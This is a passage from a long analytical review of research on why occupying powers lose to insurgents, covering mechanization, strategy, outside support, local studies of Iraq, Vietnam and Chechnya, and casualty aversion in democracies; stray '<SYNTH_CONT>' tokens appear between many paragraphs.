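MacDonald's test weakens the claim that mechanization caused the decline after 1918, but not the finding that more mechanized armies did worse in wars after that date. Those wars all fall in the later period, so a variable for the period cannot explain the differences between them. The regression also already controls for whether the state was an occupier, which for those years is nearly the same as MacDonald's added variable. To overturn the finding, a critic would need different evidence, such as evidence that mechanized states fought harder wars or that the vehicle counts are badly wrong.

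MacDonald attributes the occupiers' early success to four political advantages. Their governments were determined to win, other powers seldom interfered, local collaborators were available, and the occupiers could choose when and whom to fight. In the twentieth century, occupiers faced indifferent publics at home and hostile superpowers, and they had fewer collaborators and less freedom to choose when and whom to fight. He concludes that colonial rule had become less profitable and less legitimate.

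His added variable cannot show which of these changes mattered, because it marks only the date and type of war. The growth of nationalism would produce the same pattern. The spread of modern rifles, another explanation scholars have proposed, fits less well, because rebels could also use rifles against their own governments.

The claim about collaborators also needs some qualification, because occupiers could still find people to serve them, as France did in Algeria and Britain in Kenya. But they were increasingly unable to convince everyone else that they would stay, and a villager who expects the occupier to leave has good reason not to be seen helping it.

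### Whether the weak won by choosing the right strategy

Arreguin-Toft starts from the idea that every strategy has a counterstrategy. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, mainly by defeating its armed forces, while an indirect approach tries to destroy its will. The stronger side can use a conventional attack, which is direct, or what he calls barbarism, which is indirect. Barbarism is the systematic violation of the laws of war, chiefly through attacks on civilians. The weaker side can respond directly with conventional defence or indirectly with guerrilla warfare.

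These choices give four combinations. When both sides take the same approach, nothing deflects the stronger side's power, so it should win quickly. When the approaches differ, the war should drag on and the weaker side should win.

| Stronger side | Weaker side | Predicted winner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | Conventional defence | Stronger side | Large battles between American and North Vietnamese units |
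| Conventional attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weaker side | American search-and-destroy missions against the Viet Cong |
| Barbarism | Conventional defence | Weaker side | American bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Stronger side | The last phase of the second Boer War |

Delay matters because leaders who expect to crush a much weaker enemy promise a quick victory. When it does not come, they must escalate or look incompetent, and pressure at home to withdraw grows.

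In Arreguin-Toft's data, weaker sides won 35 of the 151 wars (23.2 percent) in which the two sides' approaches matched and 14 of the 22 (63.6 percent) in which they differed. Wars with matching approaches lasted 2.7 years on average, and the others lasted 4.9. Outside support does not seem to explain the pattern, because even weaker sides without any were three times as likely to win when the approaches differed.

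The main criticism is that researchers have to judge each side's strategy after the war, when they already know the result. Lyall and Wilson point out that researchers can count an army's vehicles before a war but can't assess its strategy in advance. They also note that Arreguin-Toft's simple comparison does not control for factors such as terrain or the exact balance of power. A side's strategy may depend on its strength or its government, in which case strategy may not be the real cause of the outcome.

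Arreguin-Toft's coding rules make the problem worse. Strategies changed during 29 of the wars, and he classifies each of these by the final combination. If an occupier starts badly, turns to attacks on civilians and then wins, he counts the war as one in which the two sides' approaches matched. If the occupier gives up before changing its strategy, he counts the war as one in which they differed. He therefore tends to record the strategy that worked for winners and the one that failed for losers.

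Vietnam is one of ten wars in which several combinations of strategies occurred at once. Arreguin-Toft identifies four and decides that, on balance, a conventional attack on guerrillas settled the war. This is reasonable, but another historian could give more weight to the northern divisions that took Saigon. His rule for bombing is even more awkward, because bombing that kills civilians counts as barbarism if a state continues it after its own assessments cast serious doubt on whether it is working. The same raids could therefore fall into different categories depending on their success.

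The Murid War, in which Russia conquered the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859, shows that one case can fit more than one explanation. Arreguin-Toft uses it to illustrate how barbarism can defeat guerrillas, because the Russians cut down much of Chechnya's forest to bring artillery within range of mountain strongholds. In a footnote, he also lists it among the wars that ended through conciliation, such as bribes, amnesties or reforms.

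Misclassifying a few wars would not remove the difference Arreguin-Toft found. If 4 of the 14 victories in the different-approach group belonged in the matching group, weaker sides would still have won 56 percent of wars with different approaches and 25 percent of those with matching ones. But his theory fits some of the best-known anti-colonial revolts poorly. France used mass killing in Haiti and torture and resettlement in Algeria, both against guerrillas. These look like matching approaches by his definitions, yet France lost both colonies.

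The theory also explains little of the trend. Arreguin-Toft suggests that after 1945 the great powers prepared for fast mechanized wars in Europe, while insurgents from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla war in China, so the two sides used opposed approaches more often. Wars of this kind did grow from 5.9 percent of unequal wars in 1800–49 to 22.2 percent in 1950–98. If weaker sides had won each kind of war at the same rate throughout, this shift would have raised their overall success rate by less than 7 percentage points, but the rate rose by about 39 points.

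The two sides used opposed approaches in only 8 of the 36 wars he classified from 1950–98. If weaker sides won about half of the 36, at least 10 of their 18 victories came in wars they should have lost under the theory. Choosing the right strategy may well have helped insurgents in particular wars, but it cannot be the main reason they began to win so many more.

### Outside support, terrain and numbers

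Outside support has the largest effect in Lyall and Wilson's table of results. Where insurgents had both a sanctuary and foreign money or arms, a state that would otherwise have had a 40 percent chance of winning had only about a 12 percent chance. The effect is smaller in wars since 1945, where the same state's chance would fall to about 18 percent.

The estimate probably overstates the effect of foreign support, because sponsors may partly be choosing rebels who are already likely to win. There is little point in arming rebels who are about to collapse. But the true effect is unlikely to be small. China began to supply the Viet Minh on a large scale when the war against France was far from won, and those supplies included the guns that decided the battle of Dien Bien Phu.

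Lyall and Wilson estimate that outside support helped insurgents even more before 1918 than it did later. Support can therefore explain the occupiers' decline only if more insurgents received it. That seems likely for anti-colonial revolts, because a colony could gain safe borders when its neighbours became independent, as Algeria did in 1956. Each empire's retreat may thus have made the next revolt easier, which fits MacDonald's argument about the political setting.

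The Cold War gave many rebels a superpower patron as well. Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) found in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* that most civil wars that began during the Cold War were insurgencies, and that insurgencies no longer dominated after it ended. Superpower aid strengthened both governments and rebels, but it helped rebels more. Kalyvas and Balcells argue that insurgency depends partly on outside support, so not every group can use it in every place.

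Lyall and Wilson find no sign that states do worse in higher country, so terrain matters less in the data than its reputation suggests. But they measure only altitude, which leaves out the jungles of Malaya and the swamps of the Mekong Delta. People without a refuge may also be less likely to start a guerrilla war, or may lose too quickly to enter the data. Rough country could therefore be important for insurgents' survival and still make little difference to the outcomes of wars that last long enough to be included.

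The number of languages spoken in a war zone may predict the outcome better than mountainous terrain does. In wars since 1945, states did somewhat worse where people spoke more languages. The result is only marginally significant, but it fits the idea that occupiers lose partly because they cannot understand what local people know. Greater overall power improved a state's chances before 1918 but had no clear effect afterwards.

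Sending more soldiers does not always overcome these handicaps. The Dupuy Institute's models of modern insurgencies combine the force ratio with the breadth of the insurgents' political appeal. In these models, a modest force ratio is often enough against a regional or factional revolt. Against a nationalist movement with wide support, the counterinsurgent may need roughly ten soldiers for each insurgent, and can still lose.

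The earlier cases fit this loosely. Britain beat the Mau Mau, who drew mainly on one ethnic group, with fewer than five soldiers, police and guards combined for each fighter. France still left Algeria, though by 1960 it had far more than ten soldiers for each guerrilla inside the country.

The force ratio can be a result of winning as well as a cause. If 100,000 soldiers face 20,000 guerrillas, the ratio is 5 to 1. If good intelligence reduces the guerrillas to 5,000, the ratio rises to 20 to 1 without any extra soldiers. A study that uses the highest ratio from each war will therefore make large armies look more effective than they are. Ratios from the start of a war avoid this problem but miss later reinforcements.

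### Later tests of mechanization

Later researchers have mostly tested parts of Lyall and Wilson's argument without repeating their analysis of who won. Smith and Toronto (2010) are among the exceptions. They rejected the link between mechanization and defeat outright, as Mehrl notes in *Rage and the Machines* (2023).

Caverley and Sechser (2017) found in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* that civil wars last longer when the government's army is more mechanized. They argue that such an army must either use violence indiscriminately and lose local support, or leave enemy fighters largely alone. The finding supports the idea that vehicles make guerrillas harder to find.

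However, the stronger side can still win a long war. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter*, found that guerrilla civil wars last longer than other civil wars but tend to end in government victories. This is also a problem for Arreguin-Toft, who expects delay to favour the weak. The difference is probably that a home government cannot withdraw from its own country. Delay hurts an occupier more because each extra year gives it another chance to decide to leave.

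Mehrl tests another part of the argument, the prediction that mechanized armies kill more civilians because they cannot tell them from insurgents. Their firepower might instead lead them to kill fewer, because civilians tend to side with whoever seems likely to win, and a government that gets willing help has less need to use terror. Rebels facing a stronger army would lose civilian support and might turn to coercion.

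He compares the same conflicts in different years between 1989 and 2016, measuring mechanization as the number of armoured vehicles per hundred ground soldiers. He finds no clear relationship between a government's mechanization and the number of civilians it deliberately killed or the number who died in combat. But rebels killed more civilians when governments were more mechanized. He estimates that they killed 190 more when the army had one armoured vehicle for about every 21 soldiers than when it had none, or 590 more after controlling for factors such as population and income.

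The gap between 190 and 590 shows how uncertain the size of the effect is. An army's mechanization also changes slowly, and Mehrl has figures only for every other year, so there is little variation to study within a single conflict. Most of the wars he studied were between governments and their own citizens. His results make it less likely that vehicles generally lead armies to kill more civilians, but they do not show that vehicles help an occupier win. An army that stays on its bases can also be badly informed without killing more people.

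In *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie describes work with Jacob Walden that tracked American and British units in Iraq by district and month from 2004 to 2008. Mechanized units seem to have caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. Van Wie suggests that soldiers behind armour can take a few more seconds to identify a target, while soldiers in the open have to return fire at once. The mechanized units' guns were also more accurate, and a commander in the vehicle could check a target before the crew fired.

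Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in Iraq and came to a much less favourable view of vehicles. Van Wie argues that the disagreement is partly about timing. Armour is useful for driving well-armed insurgents out of a town, but once they have gone into hiding, the army needs information from civilians, so its soldiers have to patrol on foot. An American armoured brigade did both in the Iraqi city of Ramadi in 2006–07. When it arrived, there were nearly 100 attacks a day. It used its tanks to clear districts, then set up 12 outposts and sent out more foot patrols. Violence fell steadily over nine months.

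Ramadi is only one case, and local Iraqi forces helped. But it suggests that the number of vehicles an army has doesn't always show what its soldiers do when they reach a neighbourhood. This may explain why Lyall and Wilson's estimate for mechanization has such a wide margin of error.

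## What local comparisons show about information and force

A comparison of whole wars has to account for everything that differed between them, including the armies, the insurgents, their foreign backers and the decade. Comparing two places or two units in the same war removes many of these differences. For example, the American divisions that occupied northern Iraq in 2003 served the same government and had the same war aims, so the government and its aims can't explain why one division faced more attacks than another.

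Local comparisons can still mislead, because armies don't choose their targets at random. Suppose an army bombs 100 villages where guerrillas are strong and spares 100 where they are weak. A year later, the guerrillas will probably control more of the bombed villages than of the spared ones, even if the bombing had no effect. Researchers therefore look for cases where chance partly decided where the bombs or shells fell. Even then, they learn little about who will win the war, since an army can do well in the villages and still lose support at home.

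### Two American divisions in northern Iraq

Lyall and Wilson compared two divisions to check whether vehicles leave an army with less information, which they could not test directly with their statistics on 286 wars. The 4th Infantry Division, based around Tikrit, was the most mechanized in the American army, while the 101st Airborne Division, based around Mosul, was one of the least. They held neighbouring areas from 2003 to early 2004.

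| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Residents in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols a day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles (for a task force of 35,000 that included the division) |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Attacks a day | 5 | The most of any American division (the average was about 25) |
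| Soldiers who died | 84 | 34 |

Between 40 and 90 of the 101st's daily patrols included Iraqi forces, who knew the language. The division also set up an anonymous telephone line and gave out the number on patrol. Weekly tips rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 by September and 370 by January 2004. By September the division's soldiers were regularly raiding arms caches and arresting people residents had named.

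The 4th's soldiers seldom left their vehicles, and one officer from the 101st said that nobody can make contact with people "at 20-30 miles an hour". Relative to population, the 4th arrested nearly six times as many people as the 101st. The army's inspector general reported that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. Some of its soldiers took suspects' relatives hostage. Attacks in the 4th's area rose sharply after the summer of 2003, while those in the 101st's area seem to have declined.

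If the task force covered only the 4th's area, it ran about 50 patrols a day for every million residents, against 31 to 39 in the 101st's area. It also had more than three times as many soldiers per resident. These figures cast doubt on Lyall and Wilson's argument that the 4th would have learned less even with patrols as good as the 101st's, because it ran fewer of them. If patrolling explains the difference between the divisions, the reason must be what soldiers did on patrol.

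The areas were also very different. Tikrit was the birthplace of Saddam Hussein and home to many of his generals. The 101st's area included much of the Kurdish north, where most people had welcomed his fall, although Mosul also had many demobilized Iraqi soldiers. The 101st's commander, David Petraeus, built formal ties with tribal leaders and set up employment programmes, which another general with the same vehicles might not have done. With only two divisions to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the vehicles from the effects of the place and the commander.

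The town of Sharqat offers a closer comparison. A river and the boundary between the divisions both split it into eastern and western halves. The 101st regularly patrolled the eastern half on foot, while the 4th visited the western half briefly and occasionally in vehicles. As the western half grew more lawless, the mayor repeatedly asked the Americans to put the whole town under the 101st. The occupation authorities refused because they did not want to set a precedent. The mayor's requests are good evidence of what he thought, but Lyall and Wilson don't report how many attacks occurred on each side of the river.

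Their sources also favour the 101st, since Wilson had been its chief of plans and many of the figures come from its internal records. There is no count of tips for the 4th. The interviews cover 25 soldiers and marines, including some from other units. Lyall and Wilson call the case suggestive, not definitive.

Early in 2004 the 101st handed Mosul over to a force less than half its size, built around a brigade with wheeled armoured vehicles. In November insurgents overran police stations across the city, and most of the police deserted. The 101st's foot patrols may have kept Mosul calm earlier, but the reduction in troops could also explain the collapse. The attack also coincided with the American assault on Fallujah, which many insurgents had left beforehand.

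Either way, the division's officers noticed that people told them less as their tour neared its end, because informants did not yet trust the soldiers replacing the 101st. Informants stay at risk for years after giving a tip, even though the soldiers who heard it may leave within months.

### The same districts under different units

Van Wie and Jacob Walden avoided some of these problems by following many units. American and British units in Iraq served fixed tours, and an armoured unit might follow a light one in the same district. Researchers can then compare the same district under each type of unit, so permanent differences between places, such as Tikrit and the Kurdish north, don't affect the result. Changes within a district still might, because commanders could send tanks to a district that was getting worse.

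Their finding that mechanized units harmed fewer civilians than units on foot and Lyall and Wilson's result can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Soldiers behind armour may shoot more carefully and still know less about who lives nearby. Van Wie says the casualty figures do not show which kind of unit is better at defeating insurgents.

He and Walden used case studies for that question, and concluded that how commanders use a force matters more than how many vehicles it has. Their main example, Ramadi, weakens Lyall and Wilson's argument about vehicles but supports the one about information. After the armoured brigade there put more soldiers on foot, it found the remaining insurgent cells using local intelligence, much as the 101st had done in Mosul.

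### Bombing in Vietnam

An army that can't find guerrillas can still attack the places where it thinks they live. The United States did this from the air on a huge scale in South Vietnam. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) studied the effect of this bombing on more than 10,000 hamlets, the small settlements that made up a village, between July and December 1969. Nearly a third had at least one air strike within two kilometres during those months.

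American advisers filled in regular questionnaires about each hamlet, and the military used the answers to rate who controlled it on a five-point scale. Kocher and colleagues matched these ratings with pilots' reports of where they had dropped bombs. They found that planes bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would not show the effect of bombing.

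The study compared hamlets that had the same control rating in July, some of which the Americans bombed in September, and checked their ratings again in December. Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. Of the hamlets under moderate government control in July, 36 percent of those bombed had moved towards the insurgents by December, compared with 25 percent of those not bombed. The government was gaining ground overall at the time, so bombing seems to have slowed its progress.

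The bombed hamlets may still have differed in ways that the July rating did not reflect. The gap narrowed when Kocher and colleagues matched hamlets on population, wealth, terrain, distance from the border and control of the surrounding district. Bombing still made a fully insurgent hamlet about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way.

They also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that influenced the bombing but should not have affected the outcome in any other way. They chose the July and August control ratings, which predict where bombs fell in September, and held the September rating constant. This version is less convincing, because in one of their models bombing a hamlet moves its rating by 9.2 points on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. Imprecise ratings are the likely reason. The earlier ratings would then contain information about the Viet Cong's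 real strength that the September rating missed, and the estimated effect of bombing would wrongly include the effect of that strength.

### The rounding rule

Dell and Querubin (2017) make a similar objection in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, and they found a better source of chance variation in how the military's computer graded hamlets. From 1970 it gave each hamlet a security grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It combined the answers to 169 questions into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each score to the nearest whole number, and merged the rounded scores into a grade. Planners who allocated air strikes saw the grade but not the unrounded scores.

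Suppose the grade depended on only two scores. One hamlet scores 4.7 and 4.50, which the computer rounds to 5 and 5, so the hamlet gets an A. Another scores 4.7 and 4.49, which the computer rounds to 5 and 4. It averages these to 4.5 and rounds down to 4, so this hamlet gets a B. The hamlets are almost identical, but the second looks less secure to a planner and is more likely to be bombed.

In a made-up example, 1,000 hamlets barely missed the higher grade and 1,000 barely reached it. Strikes hit near the first group in 30 percent of months and near the second in 25 percent. Afterwards, 43 percent of the first group had a local guerrilla squad, compared with 38 percent of the second. If nothing else differed between the groups, each extra percentage point of months with strikes raised the share of hamlets with a squad by one point.

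Dell and Querubin compare hamlets just below a threshold with those just above it. Until the Americans withdrew, the share of months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher in the hamlets just below. From this they calculate that a hamlet bombed in 26 percent of months, the average, was 27 points more likely to have a guerrilla squad than one that was never bombed. The margin of error is wide, from about 5 to 49 points, and the calculation assumes that the effect of a small difference in bombing can be scaled up to a much larger one.

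The design works only if the grade affected hamlets through bombing alone, and Dell and Querubin tested this. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had been similar beforehand. In the next quarter, ground troops, local militias and aid teams were no more common on one side than on the other. The best check comes from a 1969 trial, in which the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to the planners. After that trial, hamlets just below the thresholds were not bombed more than those just above.

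Bombing also strengthened the Viet Cong's political organization. An average amount of bombing raised the chance of an active Viet Cong political branch by 25 percentage points and lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by the same amount. Access to primary schools and membership of non-communist civic groups also fell. Guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so fighters arriving from elsewhere don't fully explain the increase. Neighbouring villages did not turn against the insurgents, which suggests that the bombing did not work as a warning.

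Bombing could also lead to more bombing. If a strike made a hamlet less secure, the hamlet got a worse grade in the next quarter, which made further strikes more likely.

These results apply to bombing with little information. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have attacked it whatever the grade was, so such strikes do not affect the estimate, which comes from places where a one-letter difference in the grade could change the decision. Dell and Querubin therefore show that bombing based on poor information backfired, but they do not show that well-informed air strikes would have done the same.

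### Marines and soldiers on either side of a boundary

Dell and Querubin also compared the US Army and Marines, which commanded neighbouring regions of South Vietnam. The army relied on heavy firepower and large sweeps, while the marines put small units in villages, worked with local militias and built schools and clinics. If information from villagers matters, the marines should have done better.

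Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the marines' side had fewer armed guerrillas and fewer attacks. In a wider area, people on that side were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. But the Viet Cong's political branch was about equally active on both sides. The marines seem to have kept armed guerrillas away from hamlets without dismantling the secret organization that recruited them and collected taxes for them.

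The boundary is a weaker test than the rounding rule. Marine officers could spend a full year with combat units, while army officers usually moved on after six months, so the marines may have had more experienced officers. The army also did much of the fighting on the marines' side of the boundary. Its Americal Division operated in Quang Ngai, the coastal province just north of it, where its soldiers massacred hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968. Dell and Querubin note that army units served in the region under marine command, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the marines' methods.

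### Shelling in Chechnya

Evidence from Russia's second war in Chechnya, which began in 1999, supports the opposite conclusion. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) examines 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near towns and villages between 2000 and 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people. The Russians shelled 73 of the 147 settlements within range of their guns and never shelled the other 74.

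Who was shelled depended largely on chance. About 71 percent of the shelling came from a base at Shali, where gunners had orders to fire at random times and for varying periods, without evidence that insurgents were moving. Most of the rest came from another base, Khankala, where drunk soldiers and accidents were the main causes.

Lyall paired shelled villages with similar villages that were not shelled, and compared the number of insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. Attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Strikes that killed more people or destroyed more property did not provoke more attacks.

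He suggests that shelling can disrupt insurgents' supplies, or turn villagers against them by showing that they bring danger and cannot protect anyone. Villagers may then press the fighters to stop or leave. This is plausible where the fighters are local men who depend on their neighbours, but a fall in the number of attacks is not enough to confirm it, because attacks would also fall if the fighters had moved away to attack somewhere else.

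### Why the results clash

Kocher and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Lyall's partly because he counted attacks and they measured control. Guerrillas who fully control a village have little reason to attack anyone there, so either side may control a quiet village. That explains some of the difference, but probably not all. Dell and Querubin also counted attacks on local forces, officials and civilians, and they estimate that average bombing made such attacks 9 percentage points more likely in a given month. The estimate is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but it is in the opposite direction from Lyall's.

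Timing does not explain the conflicting findings either. Revenge may take longer than the 90 days Lyall studied, but in Vietnam the harm to security was already visible within about three months. Too little force also cannot explain the American failure, since the Americans dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam.

Differences between the two insurgencies are a better explanation. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from the North, so angry villagers could do little to change its plans. Chechen fighters belonged to small groups under village commanders, who had more reason to listen to villagers. The number of Chechen fighters also fell from perhaps 10,000 or more at the start of the war to 500–750 by 2005, while Russia kept nearly 80,000 soldiers in a territory the size of New Jersey.

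People's expectations about who would stay in control may have mattered as much. By late 1969 the Americans were already withdrawing, and a Vietnamese villager who helped the government might soon have to live under the communists. Russia showed no sign of leaving Chechnya. None of these studies tested whether expectations explain the different results. The Chechen result also may not carry over to anti-colonial wars, because Chechnya lies inside Russia's recognized borders, which makes Russia a home government by the definitions used here.

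### How much depends on information

The Vietnam studies are the best evidence that force without information can strengthen an insurgency, but they do not prove that the insurgents survived because of such force. Proving that would require comparing similar places where the occupier used the same force but knew more about one than the other. The comparison of the two Iraqi divisions comes closest, since one of them recorded what it was learning, but the divisions differed in too many other ways.

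Chechnya is an exception, because indiscriminate Russian shelling reduced insurgent attacks there. An occupier with enough soldiers can apparently suppress a weak insurgency for at least a few months without knowing who the insurgents are, if it does not care whom it kills.

The evidence is more consistent about where good information came from. In Mosul and Ramadi, soldiers relied largely on residents to identify insurgents, and residents had to believe that helping the soldiers was worth the risk. Because they could refuse to talk, residents had some power over a much stronger army. They would lose much of that power if an occupier could identify insurgents without their help, as armies have since tried to do with drones and phone surveillance.

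## Did occupiers leave because their soldiers were dying?

Insurgents can avoid defeat if villagers won't betray them, but the occupier still has to decide to leave. The usual explanation for that decision, which is partly right, is casualty aversion, the tendency of a public or leadership to withdraw support for a war as its own soldiers die. Deaths turned many voters against the wars in Algeria, Vietnam and Iraq, but the deaths usually combined with other burdens, such as conscription, and a growing belief that the occupier could not win. Dictatorships, which don't answer to voters, have also withdrawn.

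### Mack's argument

The standard version of the explanation comes from Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The insurgents cannot invade the occupier's homeland, so the occupier will survive even if it loses. The insurgents may not.
2. The war is therefore total for the insurgents but limited for the occupier, which has to weigh it against everything else it wants to do with its money and men.
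3. Because the occupier is so much stronger, it expects to win quickly. If the insurgents avoid open battle, it doesn't.
4. Each further year costs lives and money. The people who bear these costs increasingly ask what they are for, since nobody is threatening their own country.
5. Opposition grows, the quarrel over the war gets in the way of the government's other business, and the factions that want to leave eventually prevail.

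An occupier that spreads its soldiers out to hold territory exposes them to attack, but concentrating them leaves other areas unguarded. It can avoid both problems only by sending many more troops, which makes the war more expensive at home.

Mack's list of the burdens of war includes higher taxes, inflation, the draft and falling morale among the troops, as well as deaths. In the last years of the Vietnam War, some American soldiers mutinied, many deserted, and a few murdered officers who were too keen to send them on dangerous patrols. Mack also thinks people judge an army's methods more harshly when little is at stake. He says the bombing of Dresden caused no moral outrage in Britain during the Second World War, while the use of napalm in Vietnam led to widespread protest.

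Settlers are an exception because they stand to lose their homes and power. Mack thought settlers who broke away and ruled alone, as Rhodesia's whites did in 1965, would be harder to defeat than the much stronger country they had come from.

Arreguin-Toft objects that strong states often treat distant wars as vital. Britain believed that its empire depended on India, that the route to India depended on the Cape, and that the Cape depended on controlling two small Boer republics inland. American leaders persuaded themselves of something similar about Vietnam. A state's resolve can also grow once it is fighting, as the Soviet Union's did in Afghanistan. Mack partly answers this objection by arguing that the government's view of the stakes matters less in the long run than what the war's opponents believe and how much political support they can gather.

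Mack's argument explains less well why weak sides came to win more often over time. Arreguin-Toft points out that if a large gap in power always makes the stronger side care less, weak sides should have won about as often in 1850 as in 1950. Mack says that earlier peoples fought open battles and lost before opposition could form in Europe. But states also won most of their wars against guerrillas in that period, so a shift to guerrilla fighting cannot explain the whole change.

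### Merom on democracies

Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, argues that the change happened inside the occupier's own society. He doubts that insurgents win because they care more. Rebels in earlier centuries often faced extermination, as strong a motive as any, and still usually lost. The Kurds and Tibetans have shown as much courage as the Algerians without winning independence.

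Merom argues that to beat an insurgency, a state needs some combination of willingness to lose its own soldiers and willingness to be brutal. It can partly substitute one for the other, for example by using more firepower, which protects its soldiers but kills more civilians. In a democracy, military deaths anger people who fear for their sons, and civilian deaths anger people who object to the killing. If the government responds with lies or repression, both groups also come to see it as a threat to democracy at home. Merom thinks that a minority, led by part of the educated middle class, can then make the war impossible to continue.

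How soon this happens depends on how far the state relies on society for soldiers, which he calls instrumental dependence. The table mainly uses his figures.

| War | Share of the population deployed at the peak | Soldiers' deaths a year per 1,000 deployed at the peak | When the occupier left |
|---|---|---|---|
| France in Algeria | 1.1% | 6.5 | After about eight years |
| United States in Vietnam | About 0.3% | 13 | After about eight years |
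| Israel in Lebanon, from 1982 | 2% | About 2 | Pulled back from most of the country within three years |

Israel had the lowest death rate and retreated first. Its army consisted mainly of conscripts and reservists, and the educated middle class was heavily represented among its officers and combat troops. France gave the most dangerous work to professionals, foreign legionnaires and Algerian auxiliaries. The United States drew its soldiers in Vietnam largely from working-class families. The decision to leave may therefore have depended on which social groups the soldiers came from as well as how many of them died. But three wars are too few to establish a rule, and France had a much larger stake in Algeria than Israel had in Lebanon.

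The American draft is better evidence, because the rules changed during the war. Deferments protected most college students until the government introduced a lottery in 1969. Students then had more reason to fear being sent to Vietnam, and their protests became larger and angrier. The protests weakened as President Nixon brought the troops home, even though he escalated the bombing. Merom concludes that moral objections started the opposition but the students' fear of having to fight did more to end the ground war.

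This is probably the closest historical precedent for an occupier that keeps fighting after removing most of its own people from danger. It suggests that a government can get away with more violence when few of its soldiers are at risk. But opposition continued, and Congress forced an end to the American bombing of Cambodia in August 1973, several months after the last combat troops had left Vietnam.

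Merom's argument also doesn't apply to very small wars. The economist Quiggin (2004) points out in *Merom review* that a state can fight these with spare professional forces and without asking for special funds. The American invasion of Grenada in 1983, for example, was over before much opposition could develop.

### What American polls show

*The Iraq Syndrome* (Mueller, 2005) compares polls from the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, which were then the only American wars since 1945 with sustained ground combat and more than 300 deaths in action. In each war, more people called it a mistake as American deaths accumulated. Support fell quickly at first, as reluctant supporters changed their minds, and then more slowly.

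The number of deaths it took to turn the public against a war varied widely. By early 2005, when about 1,500 Americans had died in combat in Iraq, just over half of the public thought the war was a mistake. Opposition to the Vietnam War was at about the same level at the time of the Tet offensive, when nearly 20,000 had died. Mueller's explanation, which fits Mack's argument well, is that Americans thought less was at stake in Iraq, especially once it turned out that Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction.

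Mueller also rejects some popular explanations. Support for the wars in Korea and Iraq fell without a large antiwar movement, and he thinks pictures of coffins aren't needed to explain the decline. Good news, such as Saddam's capture, raised support only temporarily. The deaths of foreigners had little effect on opinion, although by some estimates more than 100,000 Iraqis had died.

But a running total of deaths can only rise, so if support falls steadily for any reason, it will seem to follow the death toll. Heavy losses are also often a sign that a war is going badly, so people may be reacting to the prospect of failure.

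In *Success Matters*, Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver (2006) find that Americans' tolerance for deaths in Iraq depended on whether they thought the war was right and, more strongly, on whether they expected it to succeed. But Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that people's choice of president in 2004 depended more on whether they thought the war had been right in the first place.

Mueller replies that Americans have not been very afraid of defeat. Ronald Reagan withdrew from Lebanon in 1984 after a bomb killed 241 Americans, and he easily won re-election that year. Mueller is also sceptical of Feaver and Gelpi's calculation that Americans would accept 6,861 military deaths to bring democracy to Congo. So am I, since it is easy to accept hypothetical deaths in a survey. People who already dislike a war may also be quicker to say it is failing, so their opposition may partly explain their pessimism.

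A made-up example shows that the two views are compatible. Suppose voters think victory is worth 10,000 of their soldiers' lives. If they think the chance of winning is 80 percent, they will accept up to 8,000 further deaths. If their estimate falls to 10 percent, they will accept only 1,000. A bloody defeat can therefore turn them against a war even if the losses are fairly small, because it lowers their estimate of the chance of winning.

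Polls are also a poor guide to when a government will leave. American troops stayed in Iraq for more than six years after most of the public came to see the war as a mistake, and President George W. Bush sent more of them in 2007. In Vietnam, five years passed between the Tet Offensive and the departure of the last combat troops. Many people who regret a war still don't want to abandon it at once, and their answers depend heavily on the question. In August 2005, one poll found 54 percent in favour of keeping troops in Iraq until order returned. Another, which offered the option to bring most of them home within a year, found only 36 percent in favour of keeping a large force there.

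### Do democracies lose more often?

If voters' dislike of casualties were the main reason occupiers lose, democracies should do worse against insurgents than dictatorships. Lyall tested this in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010). Most earlier studies covered only democracies, so they could not show whether other states did better. Lyall used the same 286 insurgencies as his study with Wilson, and matched wars that democracies fought with similar wars that other states fought. He found that democracy had no significant effect on who won or how long the wars lasted.

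Matching matters here because modern democracies have often fought insurgents abroad, where any state is more likely to lose. Suppose every state wins 30 percent of its wars abroad and 60 percent of those at home, whatever its system of government. If democracies fight 80 wars abroad and 20 at home, they will win 36 out of 100. If dictatorships fight 20 abroad and 80 at home, they will win 54. This gap comes entirely from where the two fight, so it disappears when one compares foreign wars and domestic wars separately.

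Lyall's result is a serious problem for Merom's claim that non-democracies are not prone to lose small wars. It is less of a problem for Mack, who expected dictatorships to face similar quarrels inside their ruling elites. Voters could still matter in democracies, since officers and party leaders may put comparable pressure on dictators.

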